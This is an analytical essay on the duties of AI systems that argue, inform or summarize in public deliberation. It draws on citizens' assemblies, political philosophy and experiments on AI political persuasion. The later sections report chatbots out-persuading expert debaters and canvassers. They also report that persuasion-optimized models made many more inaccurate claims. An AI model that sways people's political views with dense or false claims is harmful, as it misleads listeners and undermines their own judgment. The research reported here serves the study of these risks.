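# What an AI system owes a public discussion when it argues, informs or summarizes

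## Deliberation and the three roles an AI can take in it

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before they form a judgment or make a decision together. Many political theorists hold that a collective decision is legitimate only if the people it affects have first had the chance to justify their views to one another. AI systems built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, now take part in these discussions. They argue for positions, supply facts to people who are making up their minds, and summarize what others have said. What a system owes its listeners in each role is an open question, but organizers of public deliberation have long had to answer a similar one about human speakers.

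The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes guidance on public participation, defines deliberation more narrowly, as weighing evidence and a wide range of perspectives in search of common ground. It distinguishes deliberation from debate, where people try to win, and from bargaining, where they trade concessions. It also distinguishes it from dialogue, which seeks mutual understanding without a decision, and from "opinion giving", common on online platforms and at town hall meetings, where people can state a view without first learning anything or listening to anyone. Much of the public talk in which AI systems appear would probably not meet the OECD's definition, so the looser definition is better for studying them.

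### How a citizens' assembly divides the work

A citizens' assembly is a highly organized form of deliberation. Ireland had held six by October 2024. Parliament sets a question, and the organizers recruit ordinary residents by a lottery, adjusted so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, gender and region. According to the official account of the Citizens' Assembly, members meet over a series of weekends, hear evidence, discuss it in small groups and vote on recommendations. The government must respond to the recommendations but need not adopt them. The 2023 assembly on drugs use had 99 members and a chair.

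Members argue mostly at round tables. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, describes an earlier Irish assembly where seven or eight members sat at each table with a note-taker and a trained facilitator who kept the talk respectful and to the point. Members don't have to be impartial, though the guiding principles of the drugs assembly required them to respect one another's opinions.

Other people provide the information. About 130 contributors gave presentations to the drugs assembly, according to the Health Research Board's *Final report of the Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use*, and the public sent in almost 800 submissions. Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees set up to consider how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, gave each invited speaker one of two roles. Its *Speaker briefing* tells "informants" to explain the range of views on a topic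 and keep their personal opinions out of it. "Advocates" present their own opinion or their organization's, but must not say anything factually inaccurate. On the first morning, four informants covered the background to climate change. In the afternoon, one informant introduced a set of ethical questions, and then five advocates had five minutes each, including one who argued for a state-led approach and one who argued for a market-led approach.

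Then someone has to record what the members said. According to a slide from the drugs assembly (Citizens' Assembly, 2023), the organizers wanted every table's record to include "potential solutions, with indication of strength of consensus or divergence" and questions that needed an answer. After each meeting, they compiled an overview of the themes that had come up at three or more of the fourteen or fifteen tables, so a point that only two tables discussed would be left out. The Citizens' Assembly's *Members' Area*, which describes this rule, warns that a theme's inclusion does not mean members agreed about it.

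An error in these notes could reach an assembly's draft recommendations, though the members would have a chance to catch it. *Reflections from the Chair* (Ní Shúilleabháin, 2026), an account of running Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss, describes how the chair and the secretariat review the summary reports and use them to draft recommendations, which the members then discuss, refine and vote on. The chair also has to make sure that briefing materials and experts are impartial.

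### The same jobs for a machine

An AI system can do any of this work. A *participant* argues for a position or adds arguments to a discussion, as the members do. An *information provider* supplies facts or explains arguments to people who will judge for themselves, as the informants and the briefing papers do. A *summarizer* condenses what others have said, as the note-takers do.

The participant's role fits an AI least well. Unlike an assembly member, a chatbot has no vote and will not live under the resulting policy. It is more like an invited advocate, who argues openly and then leaves the decision to other people. Some systems also stretch the summarizer's role, such as the Habermas Machine, which writes new statements for a group to approve.

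Whether AI should take all of these roles is disputed. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want AI to support deliberation at every stage, from drawing out people's first thoughts to synthesizing thousands of comments, while people reach the conclusions. "AI should inform and enable choices, not make them," they write, and they argue that using AI to persuade citizens violates that idea. On their view, AI should mostly stay out of the participant role.

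Politics makes up a small share of chatbot use, but the total is very large. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), Zu used AI classifiers to label the user messages in 4.30 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025, drawn from three collections. Political content, defined broadly enough to include help with a government form, appeared in 3.9% of the conversations. The share was 3.3% in the largest collection and 18.7% in a collection of conversations that users had chosen to make public. None of the three is a random sample of users, so the percentages can't be generalized to the population. Zu also cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. If one in a hundred of those were political, that would be 180 million a week.

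Zu's classifier sorted about 249,000 political messages by purpose. Of these, 64.7% sought information or explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, 11.8% asked the system to process a document, for instance by summarizing or translating it, and 9.4% expressed or argued an opinion. The classifier matched human coders on the exact purpose only about 64% of the time, so the smaller differences between categories mean little, but information seeking leads by too much for classification errors to explain. At least in private chats, the AI's usual role is to provide information. Help with writing does not fit the three roles well, because the user speaks in public while the system stays in the background. The chat logs also leave out anything AI accounts post on social media.

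### Reason-giving, balance and neutrality

Three obligations keep coming up in arguments about how AI systems should behave. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its main street to cars on Saturdays.

Reason-giving means supporting a claim with considerations that listeners can examine and reject. "We should close it, because two towns near here did and counted more shoppers afterwards" meets this obligation because a skeptic can look up the counts or object that those towns have better parking. "We should close it, as anyone sensible can see" fails to meet it because listeners have nothing to check.

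Balance means giving positions their due share of attention. If two thirds of the shopkeepers who wrote in expect to lose trade and one third expect to gain, a balanced summary of their letters reports both groups and their proportions. Saying only "The shopkeepers who wrote in expect to lose trade" would be unbalanced because it leaves out the minority.

It is harder to say what share each view is due. A fair share might mean equal time, or time in proportion to the number of supporters or the strength of the evidence, and these can give very different results. The organizers of the British climate assembly had to choose. They told informants that they could leave out any option that would clearly miss the 2050 target, and that they could say where the balance of opinion lay when answering questions. Someone who rejects the target could fairly complain that their view got no time. The organizers'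 implicit answer is that the committees had asked how to reach the target, not whether to have one. So a judgment about balance depends on an earlier judgment about what is up for discussion.

Neutrality means not favoring one side of a contested question in content, wording or selection. For example, "The council proposes to close Main Street to cars on Saturdays" is neutral, while "The council proposes to give Main Street back to the people on Saturdays" describes the same plan in wording that favors it.

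In practice, it is possible to meet one of these obligations without meeting another. The climate assembly's advocates were one-sided by design but could still give excellent reasons. A text can also give each camp the same number of lines and still favor one through its verbs, if one side "explains" and the other "claims".

### Speech norms that follow the purpose of a conversation

*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) gives the most developed philosophical account of what AI systems owe their listeners. Developers at the time were mostly trying to remove particular harms, such as stereotypes and hateful language. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that this is useful, but argue that removing faults one at a time doesn't define what good speech is. In their view, good speech depends on what the conversation is for.

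Utterances succeed or fail in different ways, so no single standard of truth covers them all. "It's raining" is true or false. Advice is good if it serves a goal the listener has reason to pursue, and a promise is good if the speaker keeps it.

For something more general they turn to the philosopher Paul Grice, who thought of conversation as cooperation. His cooperative principle holds that a speaker should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Four maxims fill this in:

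- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose needs, and not much more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, and avoid obscurity, ambiguity and needless length.

The maxims can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the case of a speaker who must either say less than the listener wants to know or say something without enough evidence. A chatbot asked about a policy that has been only partly studied faces the same choice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's main reservation is that the maxims are not specific enough to use alone, because what satisfies them depends on the setting. For example, a school textbook may simplify where a research paper may not, though both can be good scientific writing.

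So Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add ideals for particular domains, and discuss those of science, democratic politics and creative writing. They see the purpose of democratic talk as managing difference and letting people cooperate in public life. Its central virtue is civility, which they take from the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun to mean communicating respect, tolerance and consideration. They distinguish this from good manners, since a caste society may also demand elaborate displays of respect. Theories of democracy disagree about how much civility requires. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's reading, all of them rule out insults, threats and deliberate attempts to subvert public discussion, and they tend to value sincerity (honest reports of one's own beliefs) and a willingness to explain and justify one's actions. Stricter theories add that citizens should appeal only to reasons that rest on common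 ground.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described a demanding version of deliberation, the "ideal speech situation", which has four conditions. Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is left out. Everyone has an equal voice. Speakers are free to give their honest opinion, without deceiving others or themselves. And nothing in the procedure coerces anyone.

These conditions draw on a theory of what speaking involves, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. In this theory, a speaker who makes a claim implicitly guarantees that good reasons for it are available on request, and the hearer is free to answer yes or no. Habermas contrasts this with strategic speech, which aims to influence other people for the speaker's own ends. He also held that strategic speech is parasitic on honest speech. Most commentators think his arguments for that claim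 fail, but the four conditions do not obviously depend on it. They can serve as a standard that every actual meeting falls short of, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think designers can at least approximate them.

The sincerity condition is the difficult one to apply to a machine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take no position on whether an AI system could have a mind, and they are wary of letting one say things like "I'm so angry right now", which make sense only if there is a state of mind to report. That leaves it unclear what would count as an honest report of the system's own opinion. The condition might still apply in a weaker form, requiring the system not to mislead people about what it is or whom it speaks for. The Irish assemblies have a similar rule for human speakers, who must disclose any role or association that could be a conflict of interest.

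Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that conversational agents are not, "as of yet", citizens or moral agents, so they have no right to free speech, and people need not tolerate the opinions they purport to have. On this view, Microsoft did its chatbot Tay no wrong by taking it off Twitter in 2016, within a day of launch, over obscene and inflammatory messages. Developers should still build such systems to respect democratic norms, they say, partly because the speech of machines may affect whether people keep up habits of civility themselves. The argument about free speech covers only the system's own claim to speak, not whether a company has a right to speak through its chatbot or users have a right to hear it.

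The discussion so far sorts norms by the purpose of the conversation. In a citizens' assembly, though, the advocate, the informant and the note-taker serve the same purpose but need different instructions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for this. They call their three domains simplifications and say that real uses involve further considerations, including the audience, the power relations between speakers and "the specific role of the language technology". They do not explain what difference the role makes. They come closest in a footnote, where they say that for a system whose job is to summarize texts, good speech is an accurate summary.

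## Why the obligations might depend on the role

One way to answer the question that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open is to ask what listeners need from each kind of speaker and what happens when they don't get it. The argument has five steps.

1. Listeners rely on each role for something different. They look to a participant for a case they can test, to an information provider for the facts and the main options, and to a summarizer for an account of what other people said.
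2. Listeners can check some roles more easily than others. A participant's reasons are in the open, and everyone knows they come from one side. It is harder to notice what an information provider left out. People ask for a summary because they have no time to read the originals, so few of them will compare the two.
3. In some roles, another speaker can supply what is missing. In a debate, an opponent answers the participant. Someone who asks a chatbot a question in private hears no second answer unless they go looking for one, and people who write to a parliament may never see the summary of their letters.
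4. A speaker has a stronger duty to provide something when listeners rely on the speaker for it, cannot easily check whether they got it, and are unlikely to get it from anyone else.
5. So reason-giving, balance and neutrality bind the three roles differently.

Step 4, the moral premise, is hard to reject. It explains why people expect a surveyor to mention the damp in a house but don't blame the seller for talking about the garden. Steps 1 to 3 describe how people use these systems, and they can be false in a particular setting. When a chatbot argues with one person in private, no opponent is there to answer it. When a summary of three short comments is printed directly above them, readers can easily check it. In cases like these, the duties should depend on how much people rely on the system, how easily they can check what it says and whether anyone else is likely to correct it, so the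 name of a role is only shorthand for the situation that such speakers are usually in.

Some duties probably apply in every role. A system should not assert falsehoods in its own voice or pass itself off as a person. An opponent can answer a one-sided argument but can do little to answer one whose facts are made up.

### What each role would owe

A participant's main duty is to give reasons, since listeners can't test a case without them. It can leave its opponents to argue their own side, as long as it describes their position fairly when it mentions them. An information provider often has no opponent to rely on, so it has to supply the balance itself. A summarizer has to leave out its own reasons, however good they are, because readers will assume that every argument in the summary came from a contributor.

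| Role | Reason-giving | Balance | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Give reasons that opponents can check and answer | Need not make the other side's case, but must not distort it | May take a side, but must say which side and for whom it speaks |
| Information provider | Give the evidence for factual claims and the main reasons behind each position | Cover the main positions; on factual points, follow the evidence | Take no side where people's values differ; state well-supported facts plainly |
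| Summarizer | Report the contributors' reasons and add none | Keep the proportions of the source, including minority views | Treat contributors alike; keep each one's strength and tone |

Neutrality requires something different of a summarizer than of an information provider. An information provider can restate an angry position in calm words and lose little, because the listener wants to understand the position, but a summarizer that does this misreports how strongly people feel.

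### Lowering the voting age to 16

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" as a sample question for an AI mediator. The question also works well for comparing the three roles. Suppose a parliamentary committee is considering the change and 1,000 people have written in. The letters and the three texts below are invented, but Austria's law is real.

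A campaign has an AI system speak for it at a public meeting:

> I am an AI system speaking for a campaign to lower the voting age. At 16, many people work and pay tax on their wages, with no say in how the government spends it. They will also live with today's public debt for longer than anyone on this committee. Austria has let 16-year-olds vote in national elections since 2007. If you think they are too immature, what test of maturity do you have in mind, and would every adult pass it?

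A student asks a chatbot whether the voting age should come down:

> Most countries set the voting age at 18, but Austria lowered it to 16 in 2007. Supporters argue that 16-year-olds can work and pay tax, and that starting young may make voting a habit. Opponents argue that most of them are still at school and depend on their parents, and that the law treats them as children in other ways. Results from the few countries that have tried it may not apply to your country. How much weight to give maturity and having a stake in the outcome is a question of values.

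And the committee's staff ask for a summary of the letters:

> Of 1,000 letters, 620 opposed lowering the voting age, 310 supported it and 70 took no clear position. Opponents mostly wrote that 16-year-olds lack experience, and many of them were angry. Sixty said that no country had ever tried it. Supporters mostly wrote that people who pay tax should have a vote. Forty writers, some from each side, suggested a trial in local elections first.

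Each text suits its own setting. If the student got the campaign's speech as an answer, every sentence in it could be true, but the student would learn only one side of the debate and have no sign that there was another. The speech meets the standard for giving reasons but lacks the balance the student needed. If the campaign's system gave the answer written for the student at the public meeting, it would mislead nobody, but the committee would miss the challenge about tests of maturity, which was the campaign's most useful contribution.

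The answer to the student would make a bad summary of the letters. It gives the two sides about the same space when the letters ran two to one against, leaves out the local trial, and includes an argument about voting habits that the letters may not have contained. The summary would be an equally bad answer for the student, because people who write to committees are not a random sample and their numbers don't show who is right.

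The claim in the sixty letters that no country had tried it is false, and an information provider that made it would be at fault. But the summarizer is right to report it, because the committee should know that some of the opposition rests on a mistake. Silently correcting the letters would hide that. The system could add a separate note about Austria, but it would then be informing as well as summarizing, and should make clear which part is which.

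### Human precedents

Political theorists have applied a similar idea to whole countries. In the opening chapter of Parkinson and Mansbridge's *Deliberative Systems* (2012), Jane Mansbridge and seven co-authors argue that no single forum can do everything good deliberation requires, so they look at a system of connected parts, including legislatures, courts, experts, the media, protest movements and talk among friends. The system should produce well-informed opinions and decisions, promote mutual respect, and include everyone on equal terms. An individual part can do badly at one of these and still help the whole. Heckling in the British House of Commons breaks many rules of good discussion, but it gives members a reason to look for weaknesses in the government's case. Two low-quality partisan news outlets may together bring out facts that centrist outlets ignore.

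This is step 3 of the argument on a larger scale, as one of the chapter's examples shows for information providers. In 1955 Cook County Hospital in Chicago had to choose between expanding its main site and building a second branch. Its experts studied everything from parking to the cost of medical equipment and chose the branch. Spokespeople for the city's African American community objected that, because the public hospital was racially integrated, a branch in the chosen area would undercut a planned campaign to integrate the private hospitals there. The experts had never considered this and could hardly have found the gap by checking their own work, so it mattered that other people were in a position to speak up.

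Mansbridge and her co-authors put limits on this tolerance. Outright falsehoods do not help the system reach the truth, even if rivals sometimes catch them. One-sided speech helps only if somebody in the audience is willing to weigh it. And a theorist without clear criteria could excuse almost anything as a contribution to the whole. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, complains that work on deliberative systems remains "very vague". The complaint is fair here, because the Mansbridge chapter gives no rule for deciding when a fault in one place makes up for a fault in another.

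The chapter describes a danger that seems more serious for AI than for people. When the parts of a system are too closely tied, they fail together and nobody is left to correct the mistake. The chapter's example is the US government's internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, when no institution took up the better argument. If the same model wrote the campaign's speech, answered the student and summarized the letters, a gap in its knowledge could show up in all three places. Dividing the work into separate roles would then not help correct the mistake.

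The other precedent is John Rawls's idea of public reason, which he sets out in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). It means defending a position on fundamental political questions with reasons that one can reasonably expect other free and equal citizens to accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. The voting age probably counts as a fundamental question, since it settles who gets political rights. Rawls applies the idea most strictly to judges, and also to other officials and candidates for office. He does not apply it to the media or to the associations of civil society, which he calls the background culture. In his view, private citizens also have a moral duty to ask themselves which laws they would support if they were legislators, and to hold officials to public reason. This cannot be a legal duty, because that would violate free speech.

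So Rawls thinks that what people owe each other in argument depends on their position, but his reason is different. Officials exercise state power over people who disagree with them, and a citizen talking to a neighbor does not. By this test, the campaign's speaker and the student's chatbot would both fall outside public reason, while a system working for the committee would be closer to an official. His view supports varying the obligations, but not these three roles in particular. He also says that the requirements of public justification "are always the same", so only their strictness changes between speakers.

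Democratic Commons, the research project that Reber describes, applies something like this to AI. The project brings together more than thirty researchers, mostly from Sciences Po and Sorbonne University in Paris, to evaluate language models on platforms for citizen participation. It has five principles (participation, political and ethical pluralism, responsibilities, deliberation, and agreements and disagreements), broken down into 19 indicators, such as whether people justify their claims. It interprets the indicators for five jobs that an AI might do: moderation, translation, summarization, help with writing, and facilitation. For the indicator on equal consideration, for example, the project asks whether a moderator is harsher on certain ideas, whether a translator alters certain ideas, and whether a summarizer gives some ideas or groups more space than others.

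That is one set of principles with different checks for each job, which seems sensible. The summarization check still needs a baseline, since an idea raised in 620 letters should get more space than one raised in 40. The list also omits participants and information providers, although some civic uses Reber proposes, such as helping voters compare party programs, come close to providing information. Reber says that a moderator must be neutral toward contributions while participants may argue for their views, but he means human participants.

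### One standard for everything an AI writes

A critic could accept all this for human speakers and still want a single standard of honesty and neutrality for every AI output. People listening to an advocate at a public meeting know from the setting that they are hearing advocacy. A chatbot may explain the voting age, argue for lowering it and summarize a news article within ten minutes, in the same window and the same voice, and few users will adjust their trust each time. Labels may not help much. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, though the two were equally biased in opposite directions. Human advocates also tend to face opponents, while a popular model that leans one way does so in millions of separate conversations. And if taking a side excuses a system from neutrality, anyone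 who wants to spread propaganda can avoid the requirement by calling the system a participant.

The critic has some support among theorists. *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* quotes Mansbridge's 1999 statement that the wider system "should be judged by much the same standards as classic deliberation in assemblies", though with those standards loosened for informal talk. Enríquez and colleagues likewise want four principles to govern everything an AI does in deliberation: preserving people's agency, encouraging mutual respect, promoting equality, and augmenting active citizenship instead of replacing it.

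There is little disagreement about honesty, since the role-based view has the same minimum. A single standard of neutrality is harder to state. Giving both sides equal space would misreport the 1,000 letters, and giving them space in proportion to the letters would be wrong for the student. The critic could reply that neutrality means giving each position the space the task calls for, but then the standard depends on the task, as it does in the role-based view. The main disagreement is over whether an AI should ever take a side, as it does in the participant role.

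Experiments could help decide whether one standard should apply to every role. The case for a single standard would be stronger if readers trusted a one-sided text just as much after learning that it was advocacy, or if training a model to argue made its factual answers more slanted. It would be weaker if readers discounted labeled advocacy and looked for the other side.

### No AI among the participants

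Others would not give an AI system the role of participant at all. Mansbridge and her co-authors write that to deliberate with someone is to understand them as "a self-authoring source of reasons and claims", and it is doubtful that the campaign's system is one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people can hold a judge to account for misapplying a principle partly because the principle is supposed to mean something to the judge. Language models lack moral responsibility for what they write, so on this view nobody can hold them to account in a meaningful way. Democratic Commons asks whether participants commit sincerely to their proposals, as if they had to live under them, and it is hard to see how an AI system could do that.

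Enríquez and colleagues also raise a practical concern that an AI could produce agreement by persuasion, without the learning that makes agreement worth having. They cite one experiment in which messages from language models shifted policy attitudes as effectively as messages written by people, and another in which conversations with an AI changed voters' preferences. People may also get much of the benefit without an AI that takes sides. In a 2025 study by Enríquez, a chatbot asked people to spell out the arguments for their own position and supplied no outside information. Their positions became less extreme, and they felt as much in control as people in the other conditions.

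However, a listener can often weigh a reason without knowing who gave it. The challenge about tests of maturity would be just as good on an unsigned leaflet, and if nobody else had raised it, the committee would be worse off without it. The campaign can also take responsibility for what its speaker says, as it would for a leaflet. So the objection about accountability seems strongest when no identifiable person or organization is responsible for the system.

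The objection may also exclude more than its supporters want. An article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, criticizes the Habermas Machine, arguing that mutual respect and acknowledgment require people to engage with each other directly. If that is right, AI mediators such as the Habermas Machine would be excluded too, and perhaps some summarizers. Enríquez and colleagues, who want AI to summarize, however, accept systems that find agreement among positions people have written, but are wary of systems that generate statements of agreement themselves.

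The practical case for excluding AI from a public discussion would be stronger if people spoke less, or took each other less seriously, once a labeled AI joined. It would be weaker if they learned of new considerations from the AI and argued with each other as much as before. Neither result would change the mind of someone who thinks only those who can answer for their words belong in the discussion.

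### Three questions about a failure

The argument and its rivals are about what AI systems should do. Turning the premises about checking and correction into questions, and adding a question about scale, helps in judging what happens when a system gets it wrong. This test does not come from the works above.

1. How many people does the failure reach? This includes people who never see the output but have to live with a decision based on it.
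2. Can they notice it? They might spot the error in the text itself, or they might need to read sources that they don't have.
3. Can anyone else correct it? That takes someone who knows about the error and can get a correction to the same people before they decide.

Suppose the summary had left out the forty letters that proposed a local trial. Perhaps a dozen committee members would read the summary, but their recommendation could affect every 16-year-old in the country, so the number of readers would understate the summary's effect. The members would have to go back to the letters to notice the omission. The forty writers could notice it only if the committee published the summary, and their objection would help only if it arrived before the vote.

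The questions don't measure how much an error harms each person it reaches. A wrong date for Austria's reform and a wrong date for the next election could get the same answers on all three, but only the second would make people miss their chance to vote.

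## Participant: AI persuaders against expert debaters

In the voting-age example, the campaign's AI made one short speech in a room where opponents could reply. Experiments on AI persuasion often use private text conversations instead, in which an AI tries to change one person's mind about a political issue and nobody argues the other side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used this setting to compare AI systems with people who are very good at arguing. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion, and put their plans on record before collecting data.

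### The contest

In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. An "active control" group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic instead. People's ratings can move a little just because they have answered the same question twice or had a pleasant chat, so the effects below, in percentage points, subtract the control group's change. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was an AI.

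The AI persuaders were leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts and evidence. The first human group was 132 members of the public. For the second, the researchers held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. The third was 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters picked the ten issues that every group would argue, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations with strangers. The top performer among the tournament winners, the debaters or the canvassers could win £1,000.

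| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill mattered, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of the untrained public. But the AI had a larger effect, moving people by about 13 points, and it led on all ten issues. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments matched its average. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups.

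In the fourth experiment, canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise donations for that charity. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points out that giving away part of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations.

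The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the listeners from the first three experiments rated their views again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A similar follow-up to the donation experiment found no lasting effect from either side.

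### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of closing the gap between the debaters and the AI. In the first, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and find out what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims that someone could check. Their effect went up by only one point, which could easily be chance. When the researchers compared each group with the AI in its own experiment, the AI's lead had been 6.0 points before the coaching and was 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools the experiments.)

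The other approach was to handicap the AI. It normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in less than a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. In one condition, the researchers had the AI write about 55 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead, so a small difference either way is still possible. People exchanged as many messages with the constrained AI as before, so shorter conversations can't explain the drop.

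The software partly determined "human speed" here, because it did not let the debaters paste in prepared text or start typing before the listener had replied. A campaign worker with ready-made answers to paste in would be faster, and might do better against an unrestricted AI.

### The number of checkable claims

The researchers think the AI's advantage comes from the number of fact-checkable claims it can fit into a conversation. "Austria lowered its voting age in 2007" is one such claim. An automated system counted an average of about 37 claims per conversation with the unrestricted AI and about 12 with the constrained one. Across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer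 clearly differed in persuasiveness.

Listeners' ratings support the same conclusion. They rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it. The gap was only about half as large for how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation.

The number of claims doesn't seem to fully explain the results. The coaching figures imply that the debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and between four and five afterwards. The constrained AI made about 12 but only drew with them, so the debaters were apparently doing something else well too.

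Making more claims also goes along with writing longer messages and replying faster, so experiments that changed the AI's instructions are useful here. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the models one of eight prompts. The basic prompt said only to be as persuasive as possible, and most of the others described a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The appeal to moral values did worse than the basic prompt, as did "deep canvassing", where the persuader begins by drawing out the listener's own views. Tailoring the argument to personal information about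 the listener added less than half a point on average.

They also tested post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text. In the more successful method, the AI drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models. It raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Here too, the models made more claims as they became more persuasive. Making a model bigger helped less, with ten times the computing power adding about 1.6 points.

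*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a third set of experiments, by Lin and colleagues, in which chatbots campaigned for real candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election and had instructions to stay respectful and factual. Support for the AI's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, more than an average political advertisement achieves, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, about one voter in ten began supporting the AI's candidate, according to *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025).

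In one conversation that Myers and Rosenbluth quote, a chatbot told a Trump supporter who doubted Harris's honesty that she had created a Bureau of Children's Justice in California and that a tax fraud case had cost the Trump Organization $1.6 million. "i might just vote her instead," the person wrote. When the researchers told the chatbots to argue without facts and evidence, the persuasive effect fell by about half in one trial. This is better evidence that facts help persuade people than a correlation across conditions, although a chatbot forbidden to use facts is probably a worse conversation partner in other ways too.

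### More persuasive and less accurate

A second AI model checked the claims in the 2025 experiments on British issues and rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to give facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Across all conditions, the AI made an average of 5.6 claims per conversation and 16% were inaccurate, or roughly one per conversation. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, it made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, or roughly six or seven.

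The persuasion doesn't seem to come from the false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it produced more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both 2025 projects, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The false claims may appear because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

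If so, developers could do something about it. Training open-source models to imitate successful conversations made them about five points more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a campaign that puts an inaccurate model in front of voters has chosen it over more accurate ones.

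Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than chatbots arguing for left-leaning ones, across countries and models, even though all of them had instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven. An AI tool checked the claims, so a slant in that tool could in principle account for some of the gap. If the gap is real, two rival campaigns could use the same model with the same instructions, and one would give its audience less accurate information without either campaign intending it.

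Listeners have trouble noticing any of this. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### False claims or too many claims

The AI persuaders do much of what a participant owes. They make clear which position they are arguing for and give plenty of reasons. Openness about taking a side also seems to give listeners some protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists, and people who saw it as politically biased were harder to persuade. But the protection is limited. According to Nature Asia (2025), the voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still did.

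The false claims are a clear failure, as they would be in any role. But would anything still be wrong if all 37 claims were true?

Someone who likes these results could say no, because people in a deliberation are supposed to change their minds in response to facts and reasons, and here they apparently did, while stories and personal targeting had less effect. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. By that definition, a chatbot that makes 37 true claims persuades people without manipulating them. Vargiu and Nai also find it hopeful that people respond to polite conversation and evidence.

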